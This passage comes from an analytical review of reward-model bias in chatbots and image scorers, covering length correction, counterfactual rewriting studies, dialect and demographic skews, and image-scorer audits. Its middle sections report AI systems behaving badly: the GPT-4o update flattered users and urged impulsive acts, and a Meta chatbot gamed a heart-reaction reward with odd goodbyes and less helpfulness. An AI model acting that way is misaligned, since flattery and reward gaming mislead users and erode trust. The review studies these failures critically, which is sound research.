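A system that counts the strength of preferences also gives raters a reason to exaggerate. Pairwise voting has a similar problem, since Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count can reward people who misreport their preferences. But they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and pairwise scoring gives such preferences less weight. For some purposes, a developer might reasonably choose the majority's slight preference over the minority's strong one. Choosing between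 them means deciding what the target should be, which a scoring formula can't settle.

### Taking length out of a win rate

Some metrics try to correct for a suspected bias after the ratings are in. The best-known correction deals with length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, developed it for AlpacaEval, a test in which a model rater compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. They model each choice as

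P(model beats baseline) = σ(strength gap + φ × tanh(length difference / s.d.) + instruction effect).

The strength gap reflects how good the model is relative to the baseline. The second term is the effect of length. In it, φ measures how much the rater's choices depend on length, s.d. is the standard deviation of the length differences, and the tanh function levels off, so each additional word matters less. The last term allows for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting the formula to the rater's choices, the researchers set the length difference to zero and recalculate the win rate.

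Suppose two models are equally strong, the length coefficient φ is 0.6, and one model's answers are always longer by one standard deviation. The length term is 0.6 × tanh(1), or about 0.46, which gives that model a 61% win rate. With the length difference set to zero, its win rate returns to 50%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking a version of GPT-4 for either concise or detailed answers and comparing these with its ordinary ones. The uncorrected win rate ranged from 22.9% for concise answers to 64.3% for detailed ones, and the correction narrowed this range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models closer to the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena, raising the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, though this improvement fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07).

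The correction estimates what the rater would choose if the answers were equally long. But length often comes with something readers want. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. They asked GPT-4 for three kinds of answers, had people compare them with its standard answers, and then repeated the comparison with reference answers of similar length.

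| Instruction to GPT-4 | Human win rate, standard reference | Length-controlled win rate | Human win rate, reference of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

Hu and colleagues point out that the length-controlled figures differ from the human results in the first column by 7 to 24 points. This is not quite a fair test, because people in that comparison saw answers of different lengths, an effect the correction is meant to remove. Compared with the last column, which is a better standard, the length-controlled figures are off by about 6, 2 and 10 points. The largest error is the most informative, because some real merit was apparently removed as an effect of length. After the correction, the third kind of answer scores no better than the reference, although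 people preferred it 59% of the time even at similar length.

With references of similar length, the model rater's win rates were within about one point of the human win rates. Matching lengths was more reliable than a statistical adjustment in this experiment, but it requires writing good reference answers at every length.

Arena, which runs Chatbot Arena, applies a similar adjustment for style and acknowledges the same weakness. Its analysis is observational, and step-by-step reasoning may make an answer both longer and better.

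The adjustment is harder to justify for creative work. Dubois and colleagues estimate one φ for each model and apply it to every instruction, but a reader may want a long bedtime story and a short message of condolence. If the target is what readers would choose, the reward should include length wherever they value it. Some correction is necessary if the target is instead the quality of the writing apart from its length, but a single coefficient is a crude way to make it.

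### A thumbs-based reward in ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. It was clearly more sycophantic than the version it replaced. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

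OpenAI gave a longer account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers, and the preference datasets discussed earlier show the same tendency.

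OpenAI's offline tests of the update generally looked good before release, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem. OpenAI says it judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the new reward used. If users give more thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, a more agreeable model will do well in both training and the test. The expert testers provided the only check that did not depend on users' approval or a fixed set of test questions.

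OpenAI's account does not establish that the thumbs-based reward caused the increase in sycophancy. The company calls its explanation an early assessment and says that each change in the update "may have played a part". It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI does not report comparing the update with an otherwise identical version that lacked the new reward, which would have been necessary to isolate the cause.

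Meta has published a comparison of this kind for a similar signal, the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that users can attach to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward from this reaction and trained three versions of a model that differed only in how much weight the reward had. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

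In the version with the most weight on the reward, Love reactions rose by 28%. The model became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It asked about half as many follow-up questions, and its score on Meta's separate measure of helpfulness fell by 16%. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes said goodbye in reply to every message. Users often leave a Love reaction at the end of a conversation, and in the training data a message with "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have one.

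If a goodbye still doubled the chance of a reaction, the additional odd goodbyes would account for only about 2 percentage points of the 28% increase in hearts. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone, which is harder to call a fault.

Users also gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so the 28% increase amounts to roughly 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The reward model treats every message without a heart as a negative example, whether the user disliked it, was satisfied but didn't react, or had never noticed the feature. Han and colleagues chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. That correlation doesn't show that training a model to get more hearts will make people more likely to return.

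The experiment is good evidence that training a model on a reward from one-tap feedback can change its personality while improving the metric a company tracks. It does not explain the GPT-4o update, which involved a different model, a different signal and several changes at once.

### The goblins

A reward can also affect behaviour outside the setting it was designed for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced much of it to "Nerdy", one of several personalities users could select.

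ChatGPT's Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. Its instructions asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference. OpenAI also examined the reward it had used to train the personality, by comparing outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, outputs with these words tended to receive a higher reward.

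During training, creature words also became more common in samples without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion as in samples with them. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could spread the habit further. Playful outputs earn higher rewards, and some of them mention goblins. The model then produces more outputs like these, and some of its outputs become examples for later fine-tuning. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it used the words even more than GPT-5.4 had.

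OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction against goblins to its coding tool, Codex.

The evidence that the reward favoured creature words is stronger than the evidence for how the habit spread. But the 76.2% is the share of datasets, not of pairs of outputs, in which the words raised the reward, whether slightly or greatly. OpenAI does not give the size of the increase. A small increase could have been enough, given how much training can enlarge a gap, but no one can calculate the effect from the published figures.

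OpenAI infers the spread from the parallel rise with and without the Nerdy instructions, and says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer. Another change that affected all of the training could also have caused the parallel rise. OpenAI does not report training a second model without the Nerdy reward, which would separate these explanations. It also does not explain how it built the reward, so the preference for goblins could have come from people's ratings of playful answers, a model's ratings of what sounds nerdy, or the way OpenAI turned those ratings into a score.

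## Do reward models copy human leanings or add their own?

A chatbot that overuses lists may have learned the habit from raters who like lists, or from a reward model that scores lists higher than its raters would. In the first case, the developer needs to find different raters or ask them a different question. In the second, new raters won't help much, because the next reward model could distort their choices in the same way.

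Counterfactual pairs are two versions of one output that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single feature, such as the use of a list. Comparing how people and a reward model judge the same pair helps to show whether the model copies human leanings or adds its own. If reward models only copy, they should favour the version with a list when most of their raters do, and the plain version when most don't. Training on preferences from raters with different leanings should change the result, but starting from another language model should not. If reward models add their own leanings, some will appear where the raters have none or lean the other way, and these may depend on which language model the developer started from.

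A reward model can pick lists more often than people do without exaggerating their preference. Suppose 60% of readers prefer the longer version of every answer. An accurate reward model scores the longer version 0.41 higher each time, so it picks that version in every pair. An added leaning is easier to recognise when most people prefer one kind of answer and the reward model usually picks the other.

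### Rewriting an answer twice

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built counterfactual pairs for five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (defined as making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite one of its own ordinary answers to add more of one feature, such as jargon. Rewriting also introduces changes nobody asked for. It may smooth a clumsy sentence, and a reward model that scores smooth prose higher would then appear to reward jargon. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the jargon-filled version to remove the jargon, and compared the two rewrites. Because GPT-4o had rewritten both, the effect of the unrequested changes should cancel out.

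This works only if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions. They probably were not for vagueness, because the second instruction asked for more depth on one aspect of the topic, which changes content as well as style.

The researchers then calculated two measures over N pairs:

skew = (1/N) × Σ 1[r(with feature) > r(without)]

miscalibration = (1/N) × Σ | 1[r(with feature) > r(without)] − 1[most people chose the version with the feature] |

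Here 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Skew is how often the reward model picks the version with more of the feature, and human skew is how often the majority of people do. Miscalibration is how often the reward model and the human majority pick different versions. A reward model can have the same skew as people and still be miscalibrated. For example, if people and a reward model each pick the list in six pairs out of ten, but only three of those pairs are the same, both have a skew of 60% and the miscalibration is also 60%.

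### Where people and reward models part ways

Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. Prolific workers in the US and UK judged four features, and the researchers judged vagueness themselves because the questions for that feature concerned research on language technology. For structure, jargon and length, they kept only single-sentence prompts ending in a question mark, which leaves out most requests for a story or a joke.

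The four reward models tested had 2 to 27 billion parameters and, on average across the features, disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. The reward model tended to choose the answer with more of a feature (a correlation of +0.36), while people tended slightly to choose the one with less (−0.12).

These averages hide large differences between features. On structure, people and reward models mostly agreed. The reward models picked the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, people did so about as often, and miscalibration was only about 13%. On sycophancy, people split roughly evenly and the reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did. (Three commercial language models, used as model raters, chose it in about 75–85% of pairs.)

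Reward models and people conflict most clearly on length. The reward models picked the longer version in 60.1% of pairs and people in only 33.7%, so they lean in opposite directions. The reward models picked the jargon-filled version in 47.5% of pairs, close to an even split, while people picked it in only 20.9%. On vagueness, the reward models' skew was about 61%, again far above the human figure. With 100 pairs, the human percentages have a margin of error of up to 10 points, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

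The 39.4% overstates how much a better reward model could improve, because the raters often disagreed. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people flipping coins would average 75%, or slightly less if they could also declare a tie, as these raters could. The raters averaged 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. The length votes therefore show that people tended to prefer shorter answers, but don't reliably show in which pairs. Even a reward model that always picked the shorter version would have disagreed with the majority about a third of the time.

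### What the training pairs contained

The people who judged the rewritten pairs were not the people whose choices trained the reward models. All four reward models were trained on the Skywork collection, which combines several preference datasets. A reward model could match Skywork's labels perfectly and still disagree with a new group of raters.

The reward models may have learned to favour jargon from their training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 Skywork examples and found that when only one answer contained jargon, the label favoured that answer 54.4% of the time. The reward models' 47.5% is much closer to that figure than to the new raters' 20.9%, though the comparison is rough because natural pairs differ in many ways at once. The labels also favoured the structured answer in 65.5% of pairs where only one was structured.

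For length and vagueness, the correlations between feature and label in the training data were close to those for the new raters. Copying is therefore a weaker explanation for these two features, which are the study's best evidence that reward models add leanings of their own.

An older experiment shows that a reward model can learn a formatting bias from very little data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every example containing a list from a preference dataset. A reward model trained on the rest chose the list version in 51% of 200 test pairs. The researchers then added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected answer was the same text without one. When these made up 0.14% of the data, roughly 100 pairs at most, the model chose the list version 71.5% of the time. This rate rose to 77.5% when they made up 0.7% of the data, and to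 79.5% when they made up 1.4%.

The added pairs made up only 0.7% of the data, but they were the only evidence about lists, and every one of them favoured the list. The reward model copied this unanimous preference, though not fully. In an ordinary dataset, raters would reject lists in some other pairs, so 500 extra pairs might matter much less. The experiment still shows how a reward model can pick up a habit from a small, one-sided part of a dataset that looks balanced overall.

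The same researchers also trained a reward model after deleting all examples with bold text, and it still chose the bold version in 57.5% of 200 pairs. This is only just outside sampling error. If the leaning is real, it came from something other than examples of bold text.

Developers' choices about data can even reverse a reward model's leaning. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used school mathematics problems so that they could hold correctness fixed. They paired incorrect answers with correct ones of similar length, then lengthened the correct answers from an average of 171 words to 477. An older reward model picked the correct answer more often when it was long. Several leading newer models picked it less often, so they sometimes preferred a shorter wrong answer to a longer correct one. Fein and colleagues link this to training data that developers had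 curated to remove the preference for long answers.

### Retraining on rewritten answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the leanings by training the reward models further on counterexamples. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer. The labels stayed the same, so each pair now had a preferred answer without the feature and a rejected answer with it. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature and sometimes added ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

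Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the reward models' skew and people's roughly halved, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, barely changed. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in skew (95% interval) | Change in miscalibration (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
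| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Nearly all the improvement in miscalibration came from vagueness and jargon. For the other three features, the intervals include no change, and for structure and sycophancy the estimates show miscalibration rising slightly. This is because the feature appears only in the losing answer of every new pair, so the reward model learns to penalize it whether or not people like it. That helps with jargon, which people mostly rejected, but does harm with lists, which people mostly wanted and on which the reward models had already matched them.

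A developer therefore needs to know the human skew before retraining, to tell which leanings to leave alone. The reward models' skew alone isn't enough, because structure was their strongest leaning and the one that least needed correction.

The method also finds only the features that researchers think to test. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose scoring habits without a fixed list. Given a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring answer, the model describes behaviours that might explain the difference. Another step adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if the lower-scoring answer's score rises and the higher-scoring answer's score falls. The team used these results to train the model further.

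Even after this training, only 38–48% of the proposed explanations passed in both directions, compared with 35–38% for GPT-4o without special training. So a plausible explanation of why a reward model prefers an answer is wrong, or at least unconfirmed, more often than not. The test also involves no human raters, so it can show that a reward model favours a behaviour, but not whether people favour it too. He and colleagues retrain reward models only against behaviours that seem unrelated to an answer's quality, but with a poem, the main difficulty is deciding which behaviours those are.

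### Whose opinions score highest

Reward models may also favour some people's opinions over others'. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on 493 multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys. Each reward model scored every option as an answer to the question. Elle converted the scores into an opinion distribution with the formula

share of option A = exp(r(A)) / sum of exp(r) over all the options,

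which is the Bradley–Terry model extended to more than two answers. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. Elle then measured how far each distribution was from the actual answers of 60 social groups, and converted the distance into an alignment score from 0 to 1.

How closely a reward model matched people's opinions overall depended mainly on which model was used, but different models ranked the groups similarly (average rank correlation 0.67). The order was most consistent for income (0.91), political party (0.83) and age (0.80), and much less consistent for ethnicity (0.30). The reward models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. They were further from some religious groups and from people with strong political views. Describing a group in the prompt did not reliably bring a reward model closer to that group's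 opinions.

The shared ranking could mean that the reward models learned the same opinions from similar data, but it could also partly reflect how distance is measured. Suppose one group splits 55:45 on a yes-or-no question and another splits 90:10. A reward model whose scores translate to 60:40 leans the same way as both, but it is 5 points from the first group and 30 from the second. Any reward model with fairly flat scores will be closer to groups whose members disagree, and people with strong political views are less likely to form such a group. Ranking the groups by their distance from an even split would show how much of the pattern this explains.

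These reward models date from 2023, and short survey answers are unlike the text they learned to score. In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested nine newer reward models against ratings from PRISM, a dataset in which participants scored chatbot replies in their own conversations. For each group, they calculated how often a reward model ranked two replies in the same order as the participant. The gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups was 8 to 16 percentage points for religion, 3 to 8 for region and 1 to 6 for gender.

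Comparing the largest and smallest of many values exaggerates the differences, especially when some groups are small. For one reward model, a 10-point gap between religions was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). Lower agreement with a group doesn't show that a reward model favours other people's tastes. The group may have asked about harder subjects, seen replies that were nearly equal, or rated less consistently.

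Li and colleagues compared RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7B, two reward models that start from the same language model but learned from different preference data. The gap between religions was 14.9 points for RM-Mistral-7B and 9.9 for Eurus-RM-7B, and the gap between regions was 8.1 and 5.1 points, respectively. This suggests that the preference data matters, although the two models come from different developers and probably differ in other ways too.

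Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o and similar models answer controversial questions as members of various groups would, and found that non-religious answers earned higher scores than those of any religious group. This is weaker evidence about real people's opinions, because a reward model may be reacting to how GPT-4o imitates a Buddhist or a Muslim. When the researchers retrained a Llama-based reward model to score such answers equally, its average gap between groups on PRISM fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points, but so did its score on a test of difficult chat comparisons, from 84.9 to 73.9. They note that a reward model that gave every answer the same score would meet this standard of equality perfectly but be useless.

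### Dialect

Dialect suits the counterfactual method better, because a sentence can change dialect and keep its meaning. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used rules to translate preference pairs from mainstream American English into African American Language (AAL). Seventeen reward models were on average 4 percentage points less accurate on the translated pairs. All 17 also scored mainstream answers higher than the AAL versions, even when the prompt was in AAL.

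The pattern disappeared with text written by people. On 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets and their mainstream equivalents, six reward models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured AAL, and two showed no significant preference. One possible reason is that the rules produce slightly unnatural text, so some of the penalty may be for awkwardness. AAL-speaking linguistics students had rated the output of one of the two translation tools at only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. But the test on human-written text was also unusual, since the tweets answered no prompt and hardly resemble a chatbot's replies.

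Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found no uniform dialect penalty across ten reward models. On average, scores favoured standard English for algorithm problems and African American English for logic and planning problems, though all the effects were small. One developer's reward model favoured standard English when built on a base model and African American English when built on the instruction-tuned version.

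However, this comparison varied the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same. Training depends only on score gaps between answers to the same question, so these score differences may not affect what a policy learns. Mire and colleagues compared two answers to the same prompt, which is more informative about training, even though their text was artificial.

Neither study can identify the source of these preferences. Mire and colleagues suggest that preference datasets contain too little AAL, and Elle notes that finding the cause would require training experiments.

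### What a reward model inherits

A reward model starts as a language model already trained on vast amounts of text. Preference training then adjusts its scores using only the pairs in the preference data. If those pairs concern code and recipes, they may provide very little information about whether love matters more than freedom, and associations from the model's earlier training can carry over into the scores.

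Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models carry over leanings from the language models they are built on. They used reward models to score single words as answers to 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Among ten leading reward models, those built on Meta's Llama ranked words about personal achievement, such as "success", higher than those built on Google's Gemma did, while the Gemma-based ones ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", higher. Even when two reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, the Llama-based one scored variations of "Freedom" highest and the Gemma-based one scored variations of "Love" highest. The underlying language models showed the same split in the probabilities they assigned to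 these words, even before instruction tuning.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical preference data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed only during the first third of training. More data reduced the gap, which was much smaller after about 100,000 preference pairs. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned even further towards relationships than Gemma's, and their gap with the others remained after 100,000 pairs.

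This is the strongest evidence against pure copying, because the ratings were the same and only the starting model differed. If two reward models trained on the same choices differ on love and freedom, at most one of them can match the raters. The experiment doesn't show which one, if either, because nobody asked the raters.

The practical importance of these results is also uncertain. One-word answers are very different from a letter of condolence, and the controlled runs used small models. Under the definition of bias used here, a leaning that fades with more of the same data reflects too little data rather than bias. The Qwen result would count as bias only if it persisted with larger datasets.

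### Separating inheritance from rater influence

Existing studies usually vary more than one factor at a time, which makes their effects hard to separate. Christian and colleagues used two preference datasets, but these differ in their prompts and candidate answers as well as their raters. A cleaner experiment would have two groups of raters judge the same answers to the same prompts, then train reward models on each group's choices, starting from the same two language models.

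Suppose group 1 chooses the rhymed version of a poem 60% of the time and group 2 chooses it 40% of the time. The correct score gaps are then +0.41 and −0.41. The table shows how the four reward models would look under different explanations. The sizes of the inherited and added leanings are invented.

| Explanation | Model A, group 1 | Model A, group 2 | Model B, group 1 | Model B, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
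| Copying only | +0.41 | −0.41 | +0.41 | −0.41 |
| Inheritance only | +0.20 | +0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Half of each | +0.30 | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.30 |
| Copying plus a leaning that training adds to every model | +0.61 | −0.21 | +0.61 | −0.21 |

Researchers can detect the pattern in the last row only if both groups also judge counterfactual pairs held out of training. Without those judgements, a leaning that training adds to every reward model looks like a taste that all the raters share. They would also need to record the size of the score gaps, since skew measures only their direction, and to repeat each run several times to measure how much the results vary by chance.

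Community Alignment, the dataset with raters from five countries, could support a first attempt, at least for the prepared prompts that raters in more than one country judged. But it averages about 47,000 comparisons per country, less than half the number at which the difference between Llama and Gemma became small. Inherited leanings would probably still be visible at that size, so the experiment would need training runs on several amounts of data to show whether they were fading.

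## Do image scorers reward a person's looks or the picture's fidelity?

Image scorers, the reward models of image generation, give a picture a number meant to show how good it is or how much people will like it. Three audits published in 2026 reach different conclusions about what earns a high score when the picture shows a person. One points to race and gender, one to attractiveness, and one to fidelity, meaning freedom from visible alteration or flaws. These explanations are hard to separate because a picture of an attractive face may also be better made.

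### What the scorers learned from

Most scorers build on CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into vectors and places a picture close to a caption that fits it. PickScore multiplies the two vectors:

score(prompt, image) = T × (prompt vector · image vector),

where T is a learned constant. The gap between two images' scores then predicts which one people choose, through the Bradley–Terry formula. ImageReward works similarly but starts from a different model, BLIP. The LAION aesthetics predictor ignores the prompt and applies a simple linear formula to CLIP's image vector.

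The image scorers differ more in their training data than in their designs. They include the LAION aesthetic predictor (Schuhmann, 2022, *LAION-Aesthetics*), ImageReward (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *ImageReward*), PickScore (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023, *Pick-a-Pic*) and HPSv2 (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023, *Human Preference Score v2*).

| Scorer | Training judgements | What the raters did |
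|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetics predictor | Ratings of about 430,000 images, 60% of them from a photography contest website | Scored images from 1 to 10 |
| ImageReward | About 137,000 pairs from 8,878 prompts | Rated prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the images |
| PickScore | 583,747 comparisons by 4,375 users of a web app | Chose between two images made from their own prompt |
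| HPSv2 | 645,090 comparisons by a team of 57 contractors | Ranked four images by appeal and prompt match |

Developers use these scores at several stages. The LAION predictor filtered billions of web images, and the roughly 600 million that scored at least 5 became training data for the first version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. A scorer can also pick the best of several finished pictures. In fine-tuning, developers adjust the generator to raise the score. A method called ReNO instead adjusts the random noise from which the generator makes a picture, in small steps that raise the score.

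One scorer's preferences can also pass to another through its training data. *HPSv3* (2025) describes a successor to HPSv2 whose training data include 57,759 real photographs. Its developers kept only the photographs that an aesthetic predictor ranked in the top 10% of their category.

### Three audits with different tests

| | Abdel Magid and colleagues | Mannering and colleagues | Xu |
|---|---|---|---|
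| Feature | Apparent race and gender | Attractiveness | Skin lightness and body width |
| Images scored | Matched sets showing different people | 16,000 edited faces, plus real photographs | Seven versions each of 210 real and 54 generated faces, and of 54 generated bodies |
| Optimisation | Starting noise of three generators | Starting noise of three generators, and fine-tuning of two | None, only a simulated choice of the best of four images |
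| Main conclusion | Scorers encode demographic bias | Most scorers reward attractive faces | Some scorers penalise any departure from the original image |

The papers are *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026), *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026), and *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026).

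### What happens when a generator pursues the score

Abdel Magid and colleagues used ReNO to raise the scores of full-body pictures of men and women in everyday situations, such as holding a book or riding a bike. An automatic classifier then graded each picture for sexual content. When PickScore was the scorer, the share of pictures graded above "neutral" rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. That threshold is low, and such classifiers may flag women more readily than men. But a separate measure, the share of the visible person that is bare skin below the face, rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

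To study race without mentioning it in the prompt, the researchers searched for starting noise that would make a prompt like "photo of a doctor" produce, for example, a Black woman. They then optimised that noise for each scorer. Among the pictured people who did not look White at the start, 89.2% looked White after optimisation for HPSv2, 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for plain CLIP. Those who looked White at the start nearly always still did afterwards.

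Part of this shift could come from the generators. They rarely produce varied people from neutral prompts, so the researchers had to search for starting noise that did, and any large change to that unusual noise might return the picture to the generator's default. But Black, Latino and Asian people kept their apparent race more often when the researchers lowered the score instead of raising it, which suggests the generators don't explain all of the shift.

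Mannering and colleagues ran the same kind of optimisation on the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", with HPSv2.1 as the scorer. They scored attractiveness from 0 to 1 with a model trained on human ratings. For the generator PixArt-α, average attractiveness over 5,000 images rose from 0.15 to 0.87 in 20 steps. HPSv2.1's score rose too, even though the pictures now contradicted the prompt. In a smaller run of 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and 3 from female to male, and nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. Every face looked White from the start, so that run could not test for a shift in race.

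These results show how optimisation changes the people in a picture, but not which feature raised the score, because optimisation can change lighting, pose, hair and sharpness together. If a generator draws White or attractive faces with fewer flaws, optimising for a scorer that responds only to flaws would still produce more of those faces.

### Scores for pictures of different people

Scoring fixed images prevents drift in the image generator from affecting the results. Abdel Magid and colleagues used three collections of matched pictures. The pictures in each set differed mainly in the person's apparent race or gender, and were scored against the same prompts. HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked White people highest on average and Asian people lowest, even for prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person". When prompts named an occupation, the scorers tended to give higher scores to men in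 jobs held mostly by men and to women in jobs held mostly by women.

The occupational pattern suggests that scorers reward what is typical, much as the typicality bias described earlier favours familiar text. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tested this with 45,400 pairs of generated images. In each pair, one image followed the prompt but showed a less typical subject, and the other showed a more typical subject but got one detail wrong. Widely used scorers often preferred the typical but wrong image. The two groups of images had almost the same quality on one automatic scale (76.3 and 76.2), so a general preference for well-made pictures is unlikely to explain the failures.

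The matched sets are less well controlled. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that their pictures can also differ in earrings, facial hair or background. The pictures are synthetic, so a generator may have drawn some groups better than others. An average rank doesn't show how large the score gaps are.

Mannering and colleagues first tested whether people themselves confuse looks with quality. They recruited 51 people through Prolific to rank 20 sets of four faces, and kept 47 after excluding those who withdrew consent or gave incomplete answers. Participants believed that AI had made all the pictures, but half were real photographs of celebrities. After ranking the faces, they rated how attractive each one was. Of the two real photographs in a set, participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive. This held for those who ranked by "image fidelity/quality"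 (p = 0.0018) and for those who ranked by "aesthetic preference" (p = 0.0006).

The order of the tasks weakens this evidence somewhat. A participant who had just ranked a photograph first may have rated the face as more attractive to be consistent, or because the photograph was better lit.

The researchers also used these rankings to simulate a leaderboard between real and generated faces, using the Elo scale, which turns wins and losses into a rating. When the generated faces were much more attractive (by 34 points out of 100), they led by 124 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were somewhat more attractive (by 10 points), they led by only 12 Elo points, or about 52%. Because the attractiveness gaps differed so much, the two leads don't show how much of the result came from looks and how much from whether the faces were real or generated.

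The cleanest check tested HPSv3, which had real photographs in its training data, on unedited photographs. Its scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in two separate collections, which accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores. Flaws added by editing cannot explain this correlation, but photographs of attractive people may also have better lighting, make-up or retouching, particularly when the people are celebrities.

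### Does editing add flaws that a scorer penalises?

Editing one face is meant to avoid such differences between photographs. Mannering and colleagues took 100 celebrity faces and used a model called a diffusion autoencoder to change 40 labelled attributes, one at a time and by varying amounts. The strength of the "attractive" edit correlated with the score at 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS, another scorer trained on human choices. This was the strongest correlation of the 40 attributes for each of these scorers, and the fourth strongest for ImageReward, at 0.30.

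The researchers used two more scorers, plain CLIP and the LAION predictor, as controls on the basis that neither had learned from human preferences. Attractiveness was not among the five strongest attributes for either scorer. But the LAION predictor is a poor control, because Schuhmann trained it on people's answers to "How much do you like this image". Its result therefore shows that human ratings don't always produce a strong preference for attractive faces, though the researchers draw a different conclusion.

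The editing model learned from celebrity photographs and may have altered other things along with attractiveness, such as smoothness or lighting. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

Xu's audit addressed this problem by lightening or darkening only the skin in a picture, by up to 15 points on a 100-point lightness scale. If a scorer favoured lighter skin, its score should rise steadily as the skin became lighter. On real faces, the LAION predictor and PickScore instead scored the original higher than both the lighter and the darker versions.

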